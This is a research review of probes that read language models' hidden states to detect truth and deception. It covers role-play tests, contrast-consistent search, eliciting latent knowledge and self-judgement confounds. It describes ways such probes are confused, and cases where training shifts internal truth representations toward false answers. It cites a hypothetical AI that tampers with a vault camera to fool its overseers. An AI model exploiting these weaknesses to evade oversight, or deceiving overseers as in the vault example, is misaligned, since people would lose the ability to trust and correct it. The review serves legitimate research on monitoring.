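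Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. The resulting dataset of 8,916 answers includes only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in character.

A probe could pass this test by detecting the instruction to play a character, since every false answer came with one. So the researchers also put both the true and the false answer after the same character instruction. In a third test, they separated truth from obedience to instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

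The table gives ranking scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in a chat, read at the end of the turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
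| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row is the closest to the one Liu and colleagues used, and it barely beat guessing when the models played characters. Applying it at the end of the turn instead of at the last token of the statement raised its score from 0.628 to 0.900 on the first test. With the same model and the same answers, far more of the false answers would then have looked like "deception", so a low count can result from the probe rather than the model.

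Most of the earlier probes also treated obedience as a sign of truth. The new probe avoids this because its training data includes questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. The researchers themselves say its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising. Its scores on the characters, which were 0.900 or above on all three models, are better evidence. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience, likelihood and the character's beliefs, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

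The taxonomy's "deception" category therefore covers at least two different behaviors. A censored model misleads a user who wants the facts, while a model playing a flat-earther follows its instructions. Both can give a confidently wrong answer to a query while the probe is confidently right, so the grid doesn't distinguish them.

Some training changes the probe's reading as well as the model's answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false statements that those figures would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 examples per character raised these scores by only 0.05, and the models defended the false beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged.

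They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in many other areas. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended 56% of the false statements tested. The probe's reading had moved only part of the way towards "true", but if it moved far enough, the query and the probe would both be confidently wrong, and the grid would count the question as agreement. A fall in "deception" cases could therefore mean that a model has become more honest, or that its internal representation of the truth has changed to match its false answers.

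## Does a probe's lead show that a model knows more than it says?

Even if a model isn't lying, a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers might be detecting facts that the model knows but doesn't state. This would matter most for AI systems whose work people can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a system to report what it knows.

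Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose footage people would like best. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the footage could look perfect even if the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, although nobody watching could see it.

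The natural remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the AI's internal computations, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answers. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the AI represents into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when people need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human labels contain mistakes, training even favours the second reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes.

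A probe trained on human labels is a simple reporter and has the same weakness. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to train a probe without those labels.

### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turn every yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's hidden state for each. The two states differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, they subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state.

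They then fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The fit minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The consistency loss is also necessary, because a probe that gave 0 to every text would have no confidence loss.

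This kind of training sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "yes". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so their scores do depend on labels, but only for this choice.

They tested CCS on ten datasets in which both answers were equally common. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J and for T5, an older Google model, as well as the average accuracy across five models.

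| Method | GPT-J | T5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 53.2% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| Query with a shifted threshold | 56.0% | 58.8% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 61.7% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | 78.1% | 84.6% | 83.7% |

CCS leads the plain query by 8.4 points, and shifting the query's threshold so that each answer comes out half the time cuts that lead by 4.4 points. Burns and colleagues call the shifted query "calibrated", but the shift only balances the answers. The correction is fair because CCS gets a similar one when it subtracts the averages.

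Most of the remaining 4 points come from T5, where CCS leads the corrected query by 12.7 points. Its lead averages less than 2 points over the other four models, and it trails on RoBERTa.

### When the prompt misleads the model

The best evidence for CCS comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each real one, hoping the models would answer that one wrongly too. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when queried, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The query scores already include the shifted threshold, so a bias towards one answer doesn't explain the 13-point gap.

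*Cognitive Dissonance* mentions that carefully designed prompts can make models less truthful, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any. Their finding that confident contradictions are mostly rare applies to ordinary prompts.

The UnifiedQA result also has problems. Most of the models still did well when wrong answers were added. The effect on UnifiedQA was similar when the added answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt its performance more than the falsehoods did.

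A probe's accuracy also depends on which part of the model it reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's states, but on the decoder's states its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as the query's. The information was apparently present early on and became harder to extract closer to the output. This is a real gap between what a model contains and what it outputs, but it need not involve lying, which Burns and colleagues say they did not test.

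### Is it the extra training?

Casper attributes a probe's lead over the model's outputs to the probe's extra training, because a fine-tuned GPT2-XL mostly did better than the probe. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks like a counterexample because it trains without labels.

In the talk *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper mentions unpublished experiments that used "a contrast consistency objective instead of a supervised objective", in which the fine-tuned model again did better than the probe. Casper gives no numbers and doesn't say whether the fine-tuned model had labels. If it did and the probe didn't, its advantage is unsurprising. If neither did, the result is more interesting, because it would mean that a model's outputs can become as accurate as a probe without anyone supplying the answers.

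Training on labels can't explain CCS's 4-point lead over the corrected query, since neither method trains on them. It could explain much of the supervised probe's 12.5-point lead over CCS. The supervised probe may be detecting truth that CCS misses, or patterns in the datasets that can only be learned from labels.

### Facts or doubt?

A probe can also do well by detecting that the model is unsure. Suppose a model has barely seen the title of an obscure novel and guesses its author. The guess is probably wrong, so a probe that marks guesses about unfamiliar titles as wrong will usually be right. But this doesn't mean the model has stored the real author's name.

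Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Doubt about the whole question affects all of its answers, so it can't put the right one on top. A general tilt towards "yes" cancels out in the same way. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and define a method's knowledge of the fact as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

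One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. It's a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored two correct answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's probability of writing it | Model's probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
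| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model will most likely write "BMW". When asked to judge the answers, it accepts both correct ones, but also the wrong answers "BMW" and "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

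With the same scores, the choice of wrong answer changes where this question falls in the nine-cell grid. We can keep only one wrong answer, as Liu and colleagues did for SciQ, and rescale its score and the score of the correct answer, "Volvo", to add up to 1. If the wrong answer is "BMW", the query gives "Volvo" 0.02 and the probe gives it 0.77, which is "deception". If the wrong answer is "BMW Group", the query gives "Volvo" 0.92 and the probe gives it 0.55, which is heterogeneity.

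Gekhman and colleagues had each of three models answer about 1,700 questions 1,000 times each. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe had a higher average $K$ than any score based on outputs for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its lead over the best output score averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These gains are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

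This is good evidence against the idea that probes only detect doubt, but weaker evidence against the extra-training explanation. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores involved no training, and the paper's appendix doesn't compare the probe with a fine-tuned model or a prompt containing worked examples. The training questions covered different facts, so the probe couldn't have memorised the answers. But it could have learned how best to read the model's states, and the queries weren't tuned in any similar way. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, worked examples alone greatly improved the query results.

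In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues looked for knowledge that only the model itself has. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's hidden states and others read a different model's. If both kinds do equally well, they are probably detecting how hard the question is, which any model could represent.

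On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's. But the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, which could hide an advantage. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own states were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. Perhaps models differ in which facts they can recall but mostly find the same mathematical problems hard.

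The 5% is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For Gemma on trivia questions, the ranking score, averaged over layers, rose from about 0.50 to 0.53. The test may also unfairly favor the model's own states. On these questions, the other model's success is always the opposite of what the probe has to predict, so any trace of that success in the other model's states counts against them.

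These probes aren't given an answer to evaluate, so they can only measure uncertainty. The result doesn't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, but it suggests that much of what a probe can learn about a model's likely mistakes isn't specific to that model.

### Something that usually goes along with truth

CCS relies on truth being one of very few features that satisfy its two losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal ($p^+=1$, $p^-=0$) and "no" to every other question ($p^+=0$, $p^-=1$), regardless of the correct answer. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero.

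Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a feature or that training would find it, but their experiments show that this can happen. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Its accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's, though they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. Such a probe resembles the reporter that predicts what a person would believe.

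The losses may not contribute much to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried using the main axis along which the contrast pairs differ, and this scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

Supervised probes worked well in all these experiments because labels rule out features like "Banana", though they can't rule out a feature that matches the truth throughout the training data. In Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt gives Gemma 2 9B a secret 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling it to allies and giving rivals the opposite. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had a ranking score of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the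 same hidden states. It had about twice as much data and may have been reading a copy of the number from the prompt, but the truth was still recoverable.

Outside such games, a probe may confuse truth with the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models with up to 14 billion weights answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times. Lu took one right and one wrong answer from each question that had both, and asked the model whether each was correct. The analysis uses only pairs for which the model was confident in both judgements. Correct answers that the model judged wrong, and wrong answers that it judged correct, can show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's judgement.

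Lu first computed a direction from the difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, this direction ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above correct answers it had rejected in all eight tests, with scores from 0.567 to 0.874.

Lu then separated the two influences. The correctness direction averages the difference between correct and wrong answers among endorsed answers and among rejected ones:

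$$W_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_{\text{correct, endorsed}}-\mu_{\text{wrong, endorsed}})+(\mu_{\text{correct, rejected}}-\mu_{\text{wrong, rejected}})\right]$$

Each $\mu$ is the average hidden state of one group. The self-judgement direction is computed in the same way, with endorsed and rejected answers as the two groups. The table gives the ranking scores on the conflicting cases, with eight tests in each cell.

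| Direction | Tested on the same subject | Tested on the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | 0.649–0.915 | 0.572–0.928 |
| Correctness | 0.219–0.483 in seven tests, above 0.5 in one | 0.167–0.441 |

Within a subject, the correctness direction beat chance only for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and across subjects it never did. The self-judgement direction beat chance every time. The same pattern appeared on two other question sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA.

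The hidden states may still contain information about correctness when scores are below 0.5. Suppose a state has two numbers, and that being correct adds (1, 1) to it while being endorsed adds (0, 3). A rejected correct answer is at (1, 1) and an endorsed wrong answer is at (0, 3). The correctness direction, (1, 1), gives the correct answer 2 and the wrong answer 3, so it ranks them in the wrong order. A probe that read only the first number would rank them correctly. Lu tested differences between averages, not logistic regression, which could learn to ignore the second number if its training data had enough conflicting cases. Lu also selected the cases for confident conflicts, so the scores don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

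If a probe mostly tracks the model's judgement of an answer, its lead over the model's answers reflects a gap between answering and judging, and asking the model to judge the answer could also reveal that gap. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model to judge answers, and their probe still did better. They trained it mainly on questions the model already answered correctly, so the right answer was usually also the one the model preferred, and the probe could have learned to track preference instead of correctness. But a probe that tracked only preference would be very unlikely to give its top score to an answer the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts, as theirs did.
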